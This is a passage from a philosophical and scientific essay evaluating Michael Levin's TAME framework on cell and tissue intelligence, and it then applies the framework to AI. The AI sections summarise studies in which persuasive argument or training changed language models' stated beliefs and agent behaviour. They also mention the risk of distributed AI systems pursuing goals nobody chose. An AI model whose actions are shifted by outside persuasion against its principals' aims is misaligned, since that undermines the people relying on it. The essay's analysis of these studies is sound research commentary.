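The planarian flatworms that Chis-Ciure and Levin used to calculate search efficiency regrow heads that resist barium, which blocks the potassium channels cells need to control their voltage. Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) compared gene activity in ordinary and resistant heads and found changes in relatively few genes. Levin argues that planarians never meet barium in nature, so they are unlikely to have evolved a response to it, and that their cells do not turn over fast enough for resistant ones to take over by selection. He concludes that the cells navigated a very large space of possible gene activity.

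Comparing gene activity before and after adaptation shows which genes changed their activity, but not how the cells arrived at those changes. Levin himself suggests that the cells may respond to barium as they would to other causes of overexcitation, for which evolution has prepared them. If so, they would not need to search through thousands of genes. Levin would count this as generalisation, a mark of intelligence, while a physiologist could call it a broad stress response.

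Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by sampling cells throughout the regrowth. If the cells are searching, the samples should contain traces of gene changes that were tried and abandoned, whereas in a prepared response the cells should change the same few genes fairly directly. Either way, the result provides little evidence about the axis of persuadability, because the experimenters gave the worms a problem but did not steer them towards a particular solution.

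### How cells might form a larger Self

If tissues have goals that single cells lack, something has to join the cells together, and Levin proposes gap junctions as one important means. An ordinary chemical signal binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, so the cell can treat it as coming from outside. A pulse of calcium that passes through a gap junction arrives inside the cell with no mark of its origin, so the cell reacts as if the event that caused the pulse had happened to itself. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for that cell but a true memory for the group, since the event did happen to one of its members.

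Levin argues that coupling between cells blurs the boundaries between them and lets the group sense, remember and act over a larger area. It also discourages cheating, because a cell that harms a neighbour it is coupled to is soon affected itself.

Biologists have good evidence that signals pass between cells in this way, but Levin's claim that the cells become a larger Self as a result is a hypothesis. Gap junctions connect heart muscle cells too, and they let the heart beat in step without obviously giving it new goals. Unmarked signals also cause problems. A tissue that has to replace a missing foot needs information about where the injury is, and if its cells shared everything, they would lose the voltage differences that make up a pattern. Levin's account therefore depends on junctions that open and close selectively, as real ones do.

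The other part of Levin's proposal is stress, the pressure to take corrective action. When a developing organ is in the wrong place, its cells release stress signals that disturb the cells around them, which become more likely to move if moving reduces the disturbance. The cells don't need information about what a correct face looks like. Levin presents this only as a possibility. An experimenter could test it in the tadpoles by blocking a candidate stress signal, leaving the cells' ability to move intact, and checking whether the faces still improved.

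Levin's account of cancer applies the same idea in reverse. Cancer-causing genes and chemicals can close gap junctions. He suggests that when a cell is cut off from its neighbors this way, its Self shrinks back to that one cell, which then treats the rest of the body as its environment and multiplies at the body's expense. Levin cites experiments in which researchers gave tadpoles a cancer-causing gene and an ion channel that made the cells' interiors more negative. The tissue formed normally even though the cancer gene was strongly active. In other experiments, disturbing the electrical connections between cells made pigment cells spread like melanoma in tadpoles with normal genes.

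These measured effects on tumours matter whatever one thinks about Selves, but they do not show that the cells' goals shrank. Gap junctions also carry molecules that help to regulate growth, so closing them could free a cell from that control without shrinking its goals. The flatworm results also complicate the hypothesis, because octanol partly uncoupled the worms' cells and most of the worms still built well-organised bodies, with one head or two. Levin could answer that the uncoupling was brief and incomplete. The hypothesis would be easier to test if he said how much uncoupling should produce a tumour and how much should produce a second head.

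### How much depends on bioelectricity?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, in his post *Why TAME is lame* (2024), accused Levin of exaggerating the role of bioelectricity. Levin accepts that bioelectricity works alongside gene networks, chemistry and mechanical forces. The dispute is over his stronger claim that it is also a unique computational layer that gives access to what a tissue is trying to build.

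Evidence from outside Levin's group supports the idea that electricity influences the head-to-tail axis. According to the review *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control the direction of that axis in planarian fragments in the 1940s and 1950s. Biologists can also produce two-headed planarians by silencing the gene for β-catenin, a protein in one of the main pathways that set the axis. The pump-blocking drug that Durant and colleagues used suppresses the extra heads even when this gene is silenced, which is further evidence for the influence of electricity.

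Factors other than voltage also affect how many heads a planarian regrows. Silencing β-catenin can produce two heads, and the review of planarian regeneration reports that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine pathways can produce worms with two heads or none. The treatments used to change voltage are also not purely electrical, because gap junctions carry small molecules as well as ions, and a pump that moves hydrogen ions may affect acidity as well as voltage. Durant and colleagues could not add ion channels to chosen cells because the genetic tools to do this in planarians did not exist. They also acknowledged that genes they had not examined might differ in the altered worms.

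Frogs allow a cleaner test. Levin describes an experiment in which researchers put an ion channel into embryonic cells that would normally become gut. The channel gave the cells a voltage typical of a developing eye, and an eye grew on the gut. Neighbouring cells without the channel helped to build it. This supports the claim that voltage can start or redirect the building of complex structures. It is much less certain whether the voltage pattern also stores the plan or only helps to select among plans that genes and chemistry supply.

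Jaeger's charge does little to weaken the tadpole studies, because they hardly depend on bioelectricity. Pinet and colleagues linked the correction of faces to two enzymes that break down the material between cells, and possibly to the hormone prolactin. Levin and Resnik also say that bioelectricity is only a convenient example and that other systems can have the same capacities. If Jaeger is right, this counts more against Levin's biological hypotheses than against TAME.

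### Did anyone need the mental vocabulary?

Levin and Resnik argue that mental vocabulary is justified because it has led to discoveries. They write that researchers found the results by extending concepts from the sciences of mind to cells and tissues, and that knowing the properties of genes and proteins was not enough.

The flatworm and tadpole experiments were done years before Levin published TAME in 2022, so they could not have tested the framework as he stated it that year, though he says that similar ideas guided them. Marsh and Beams changed the flatworm's axis long before anyone spoke of the collective intelligence of cells. In 1945, Fankhauser described the kidney tubules that Levin and Resnik use as an example of problem-solving.

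The normal-looking worms are better evidence. Durant and colleagues cut them again because they suspected that a stored pattern might differ from the current body. Someone who thought only about the genes active at the wound would have had less reason to try this. But the experiment came from ideas about memory, circuits and a target shape, which an engineer can use without attributing preferences or a Self to the worm.

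Physical models can also explain some of the results. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut the heads off flatworms of one species and briefly treated the animals with octanol. Some regrew heads shaped like those of three other species. Levin describes these shapes as targets in a space of possible anatomies, but the researchers reproduced the changes with a computer model of cells and physical forces.

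Levin and Resnik also appeal to efficiency. They cite a frog's leg that regrew over a year and a half after a 24-hour treatment, which took far less work than directing each cell would. But biologists have also made fruit flies grow extra eyes by switching on a single gene. A small trigger with a large effect shows that the body can run a complicated routine on its own, but we can't tell from this whether to describe the trigger as a message or as a switch.

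Another of Levin's predictions has the same weakness. He expects the genes involved in memory and learning to overlap with those that shape the body. Some shared genes are already known, such as those for ion channels. But evolution reuses proteins for many purposes, so a biologist who thinks tissues have no cognition would also expect this overlap.

Levin and Resnik argue that only an experiment that disturbs a system can reveal intelligence, however complicated the system looks. This is their reply to critics who may suspect them of mistaking complexity for intelligence. It is a good rule, and it excludes many impressive patterns that form without correcting any error, but the tadpoles pass such a test.

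However, the test they pass is for persistence and plasticity, which Levin and Resnik also credit to a thermostat. Simple feedback controllers often overshoot and return, as some of the organs do. Control theory is enough to explain these results, with molecular biology explaining how the parts work. The mental vocabulary would add something if it predicted an ability that a fixed regulator lacks, most obviously learning.

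### From rewriting to training

So far the clearest reports of training come from computer models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. Biswas and colleagues examined such models in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (2021) and *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022). Levin and Resnik describe the result as Pavlovian conditioning. A network starts responding to a neutral stimulus after receiving it together with one that already triggered the response, as Pavlov's dogs started salivating at a signal that had accompanied food.

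A very small network can do this without changing its wiring. Suppose stimulus U always switches on a response gene, and stimulus N does so only when another gene, L, is on. L starts off, switches on when U and N arrive together, and then keeps itself on. N alone has no effect at first, but after one pairing with U it produces the response, because L is still on.

By TAME's standard this is a simple form of learning, and an experimenter who knew nothing about L could still train the network. But the ability is modest, because the trained response never fades, as a dog's does if the signal keeps coming without food. An experimenter who knows about L can also switch it on directly just as easily. Training is better only when the network is too complicated to understand or too hard to reach.

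Living cells are both, which is why Levin hopes that doctors could use timed pulses of drugs to change how cells respond, for example to restore the effect of a drug that has stopped working. The simulations make this worth trying, but they don't show that it works in a cell, where molecules decay, other pathways interfere and the model may have left out something important. They therefore support placing only the simulated networks, not the ones in living cells, near the trained animal on Levin's axis of persuadability.

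In 2022 Levin predicted that tissues could be trained to build chosen structures, which his laboratory was still testing. He proposed nutrients or endorphins as rewards and electric shock as punishment, and pointed to clinical signs of learning in the heart, bone and pancreas. By February 2026 Levin and Resnik were writing that researchers can train cells, tissues and molecular pathways, citing Mathews and colleagues. But they still listed training towards complex anatomical outcomes as a direction for future research, and they gave no example of a tissue that had learned to build a chosen structure for a reward.

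Such an experiment would need a control, because food makes tissue grow whether or not the tissue learns. Researchers could reward one group of regenerating limbs with food whenever they grew towards an arbitrary target, such as a slightly wider foot. Each limb in a second group would be paired with one in the first and get the same amount of food at the same times, regardless of its own growth. If only the first group grew wider feet, and regrew them without rewards after a later amputation, neither a fixed setpoint nor better nutrition would explain the result.

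## What does TAME say about artificial systems, and is it right?

Levin meant TAME to cover machines as well as tissue. He does not let origin or material settle how much agency a system has, so a robot or a program needs the same kind of testing as a tadpole. He thinks modern machines are moving towards the persuadable end of the axis, but he warns against placing thermostats and "simple AIs" too high on it. Levin and Resnik include computer programs, robots and corporations among possible agents.

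People usually know where a simple machine's goal came from. A thermostat, for example, regulates temperature because someone wanted a warm house. The goals of composite systems, such as robot swarms or markets full of trading programs, are harder to trace because each of the many parts follows its own rules. Levin argues that no mature science explains where these goals come from. He treats this as a safety problem because powerful distributed systems could pursue goals that nobody chose, and people need those goals to align with their own. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, write that learning to predict and control the goals of collective systems is likely to be "of existential importance".

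Levin described the danger differently in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*. He said that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will be because people refused to learn to relate to unfamiliar minds, not because of anything the AI does. This is hard to accept as it stands. If a group of trading programs drained a bank, a more open-minded attitude toward them would not have saved the money. But Levin counts predicting a system's goals as part of relating to it, and TAME suggests a way to do that. Engineers could disturb the whole group of programs and see which state it returns to, since inspecting each program separately might miss a goal that only the group has.

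### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that could not contain unknown mechanisms, so they used three textbook methods for sorting numbers. Normally one program has access to the whole row and moves the numbers. In this study, each of 100 numbers was a "cell" running its own small program. In their version of bubble sort, a cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour once all the cells to its left are in order. In selection sort, a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and takes that position if the number there is larger.

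The researchers also disabled up to three cells. A disabled cell could not start a move, and in some runs other cells could not move it either. The cell-based versions ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones. With one disabled but movable cell, bubble sort averaged zero errors over 100 runs.

The researchers then looked for delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal in order to reach it later. They measured "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the cell on their left. Whenever sortedness fell and then recovered, they calculated:

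D = (rise − fall) ÷ fall

If sortedness fell from 60% to 56% and then rose to 61%, D would be (5 − 4) ÷ 4, or 0.25. For cell-based bubble sort, the average D was 0.24 with no disabled cells and rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet obstacles, although nobody wrote backtracking into the code. The centrally controlled versions of both methods showed the same upward trend.

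A plainer description does at least as well. The table follows bubble sort as it puts four numbers in order.

| Row | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs in the wrong order anywhere in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Every swap in bubble sort and insertion sort removes one wrong-order pair from the row. Swapping the 4 and the 1 does this too, though it looks like a step backwards if one checks only neighbours. Measured by the number of wrong-order pairs, the row never moves away from its goal, whereas the dog at the fence had to move away from its goal to reach it.

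The rise in D is not clear evidence of more backtracking either, because D is a ratio. A fall of two points followed by a rise of three gives a D of 0.5, twice the value in the example above, although the row went back only half as far. Zhang and colleagues also describe the cells' programs as having no feedback, since no cell checks whether its moves have worked. Disabled cells change which swaps are possible, which could change D even if no cell responds to them as obstacles.

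The researchers also mixed cells that used different sorting methods. Cells of the same type clustered together during sorting, although none could detect another's type. On a scale where random mixing scores 0.5, bubble and selection cells reached 0.72, compared with 0.65 when the two groups ran the same program and differed only in their labels. Levin calls such behaviour "side-quests" in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. But selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, and Zhang and colleagues think this difference in speed could explain the clustering, because cells that move at similar speeds would end up near each other.

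One result bears on the goals of composite systems. The researchers mixed cells that sorted into increasing order with cells that sorted into decreasing order, and the rows settled at a sortedness of about 42%, 74% or 38%, depending on which sorting methods each row combined. Nobody had written these values into the code. But an experimenter would have to disturb a row and see it return to the same sortedness before calling that state a goal.

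The study supports Levin's modest claim that people can overlook what a program does even when they wrote it. But it gives no reason to place the program further along the axis of persuadability, because the swap rule is more useful for predicting or changing the row than the idea that the row is patient.

### Can an argument change a language model's plans?

Language models are stronger candidates for the human end of the axis, because people influence them mainly by talking to them. Pillay (2026) reports in *Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* that Levin thinks it is useful to say that AIs, like plants, have minds. In the conversation with Perez, however, he said that current systems have "extremely low agency".

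A gradualist can hold both views, but they are hard to reconcile with the axis. One sentence can redirect a language model, so if the axis ranked systems only by the effort needed to influence them, the model would rank near a human. Levin's explanation is that anything that talked used to face the same struggle for existence as its listener, and engineers have now built systems that talk without facing it. If he is right, a system can be very easy to influence with words and still have little agency, and no single axis can represent both.

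For Levin, a system at the human point on the axis must also change its motivation, plans, values and commitments in response to an argument. A model doesn't meet this condition merely by generating the words "I've changed my mind."

*Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether a new opinion carries over into action, though it was not designed to test TAME. The researchers asked agents built on three small language models for an opinion on a controversial topic, gave them a persuasive sentence for the other side, and had them restate their position. The agents then wrote code or did research on the web. Persuaded and unpersuaded agents did not differ reliably in how they worked.

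A change in stated opinion was also poor evidence that persuasion had worked. In a separate test, the researchers asked unrelated questions after the persuasion and then checked the opinion again. With GPT-4.1 nano, the opinion changed and stayed changed in 63% of trials after a logical appeal, but also in 52% of trials without persuasion. With Llama 3.1 8B, lasting changes were more common without persuasion (87%) than after a logical appeal (72%).

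The researchers deliberately chose opinions unrelated to the task, so the lack of carry-over does not show that these agents fall short of the human point on the axis. A person who changes her mind about online privacy has no reason to research diabetes drugs differently. In another condition, the researchers told agents, in the same message as the task, that they held a certain belief. These agents made 26.9% fewer searches than agents told they were neutral. An irrelevant belief changed how thoroughly they worked, which looks more like a signal triggering behaviour than an agent following reasons.

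Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran a closer test, in which the actions concerned the same issues as the persuasion. One model tried to persuade another over ten rounds of argument about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The researchers compared the second model's stated views and chosen actions before and after the conversation. When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often (37.8%) than its stated view (27.2%).

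Conversation can therefore change a model's behaviour, though not always in line with its statements. It is less clear that the reasons offered caused the change. GPT-5's behaviour changed in 40% to 44% of cases whether the persuader used information, values, social norms, empathy or endorsements from prominent people. Humans also respond to endorsements, but a test of rational persuasion has to compare good arguments with bad ones. Stronger models have since replaced those tested, which date from 2025.

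Training can produce wider changes. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained small models in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The instilled beliefs persisted in other roles and affected unrelated tasks. After being told that an answer was wrong, models with certain negative beliefs were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up than models with the opposite beliefs. The method resembles animal training, because the trainer doesn't need to know where the model stores a belief. But it also resembles rewiring, because an outside program adjusts the model's internal connections.

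Suppose a company's AI agent always books the cheapest flight. An experimenter could give some copies of the agent a sound argument that late arrivals cost the company more in missed meetings than cheap flights save, and give others an equally long and confident argument whose figures don't support that conclusion. Rational persuasion would be a good explanation if only the first group began to consider arrival times, applied the same reasoning to trains unprompted, and went back to the cheapest flights when told that the figures were wrong. The agents would also need a memory that lasts between sessions, or the commitment would end with the conversation.

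### Jaeger's case against machine agents

Johannes Jaeger would not accept even a successful result as proof of agency. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms are agents because they make themselves. A cell produces and assembles its own parts, whereas engineers build a computer and keep its software separate from its hardware. He adds that organisms live in a "large world" and algorithms in a small one, however much data people give them. He told Sheffield in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world* that the meaning in a language model's answers comes from the people who prepare its training data, set its targets and write its prompts.

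Jaeger's main argument is that defining intelligence as problem-solving leaves out judgement, the ability to recognise which problems matter. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he gives the example of a bacterium that approaches sugar and avoids poison. The bacterium has to work to stay in existence, so things can be good or bad for it. A computer doesn't have to do this, and its values come from outside. His argument directly challenges TAME, which measures intelligence by skill in reaching goals, wherever those goals came from.

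In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), Jaeger attacks a thought experiment by the computer scientist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. They imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. If the mind survives every replacement, it cannot depend on biological material. Jaeger objects that nobody can list everything a neuron does, because its functions change with its history and surroundings. An engineer could therefore never be sure that an artificial neuron was equivalent to the original, unlike a shipbuilder replacing a plank, which has a fixed shape and job.

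Jaeger says that living things differ from machines in their organisation, not their ingredients, so Levin's point about materials does not refute him. But his objection shows only that engineers could not be certain in advance that the replacement would work, and he accepts that whether it would is an empirical question. He also allows that people might one day build a device with judgement, although he expects it to need a radically different design from today's computers.

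Jaeger's argument about judgement is stronger, but it has a gap. Evolution gave the bacterium its preference for sugar, so the bacterium did not choose its goal any more than a program does. Jaeger can reply that sugar keeps the bacterium alive, while a chess program loses nothing when it loses a game. The difference is real, but he still has to show that it limits what the program can do.

### Levin's reply

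Levin rejects both the general view that living things are not machines and the view that they are. In *Living Things Are Not Machines*, he treats "machine" and "organism", like mental terms, as testable proposals for how to interact with a system. Treating a patient as a machine works well for a surgeon repairing a hip but would work badly for a psychotherapist.

Levin also complains that his opponents rarely define "machine", but Jaeger does, as a device that executes instructions and does not make itself. Levin argues that people's models of machines are incomplete too, and he thinks the sorting study shows this. But the surprises in that study follow from a fixed, known set of rules, and anyone can reproduce them by running the code. They therefore don't answer Jaeger's claim that no fixed set of rules covers everything a cell might do.

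Levin and Jaeger agree on more than their slogans suggest. Levin told Perez that the parts of today's machines are "pretty dumb", whereas living things solve problems at every level. He added that engineers decide where a robot ends and the outside world begins, while an embryo has to work this out for itself, and that organisms are always close to starvation. He expects engineers to reproduce these features eventually, but he and Jaeger still disagree about whether a system that lacks them has a little agency or none.

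Levin's proposal does not settle this, because the two men are partly answering different questions. Treating a chess program as if it had desires may be the best way to beat it, even if nothing matters to the program. To test their views against each other, researchers could build two robots with the same sensors and computing power. One would have to find its own energy and replace its own worn parts, while technicians maintained the other and set its targets. The researchers would then put both robots in a place with a hazard and a useful resource that the designers had not anticipated.

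If Jaeger is right, only the self-maintaining robot should start treating the hazard and the resource as important without new instructions. If the other robot did equally well, self-maintenance would seem unnecessary for this kind of judgement. If the other robot kept failing no matter how much engineers improved its software, Levin could still call the difference a matter of degree, but he would have to explain why better software never reduced it. The test would be fair only if Jaeger agreed beforehand not to dismiss the other robot's success as mimicry.

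### Control and moral concern

Levin rejects likeness to a human brain as the test for moral concern. He asks how people would judge an eloquent, friendly visitor from another planet who looked metallic and might have been created partly by other minds. He also imagines people discovering computer chips and wires under their own skin. Most would be upset, he says, but they could instead conclude that chips can give rise to a rich inner life.

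These examples count against the view that material alone decides the matter, but they are less helpful with a language model. People who found chips in their own heads would still know that they had experiences, whereas a chatbot's users can judge it only by its behaviour. As Pillay notes, developers have trained chatbots to play the part of a helpful assistant, so a chatbot's friendly manner is weak evidence of what it is like inside. Levin himself says it is easy to be fooled.

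Agency is not a sufficient test of moral importance either. Levin warns that a social collective may override its members. A state or company can sacrifice its citizens or employees, much as a body can pursue a goal that kills some of its cells. Levin's measure of how far an agent's goals extend therefore can't also determine whose interests come first. If it did, a company with a fifty-year plan would matter more than a worker who hopes to get through the month.

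Ease of control also does not show that a system can be harmed. A thermostat responds perfectly to a new setpoint, but we have no reason to think the change hurts it. A patient who wakes during surgery while paralyzed by a drug cannot respond to rewards or arguments, yet may be in terrible pain. Even if TAME showed that talking is the best way to influence a language model, that would not settle whether anything is good or bad for the model.

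Jaeger's account addresses harm more directly, because it ties good and bad to a system's own survival. He calls concern for AI welfare "bizarre" and describes current systems as lifeless machines. But by his standard poison is bad for a bacterium, and few people think this alone makes bacteria deserve moral concern. If beings deserve moral concern because they can feel, self-maintenance would matter only if feeling depends on it. Jaeger's comparison of bacteria with computers does not show that feeling depends on self-maintenance.
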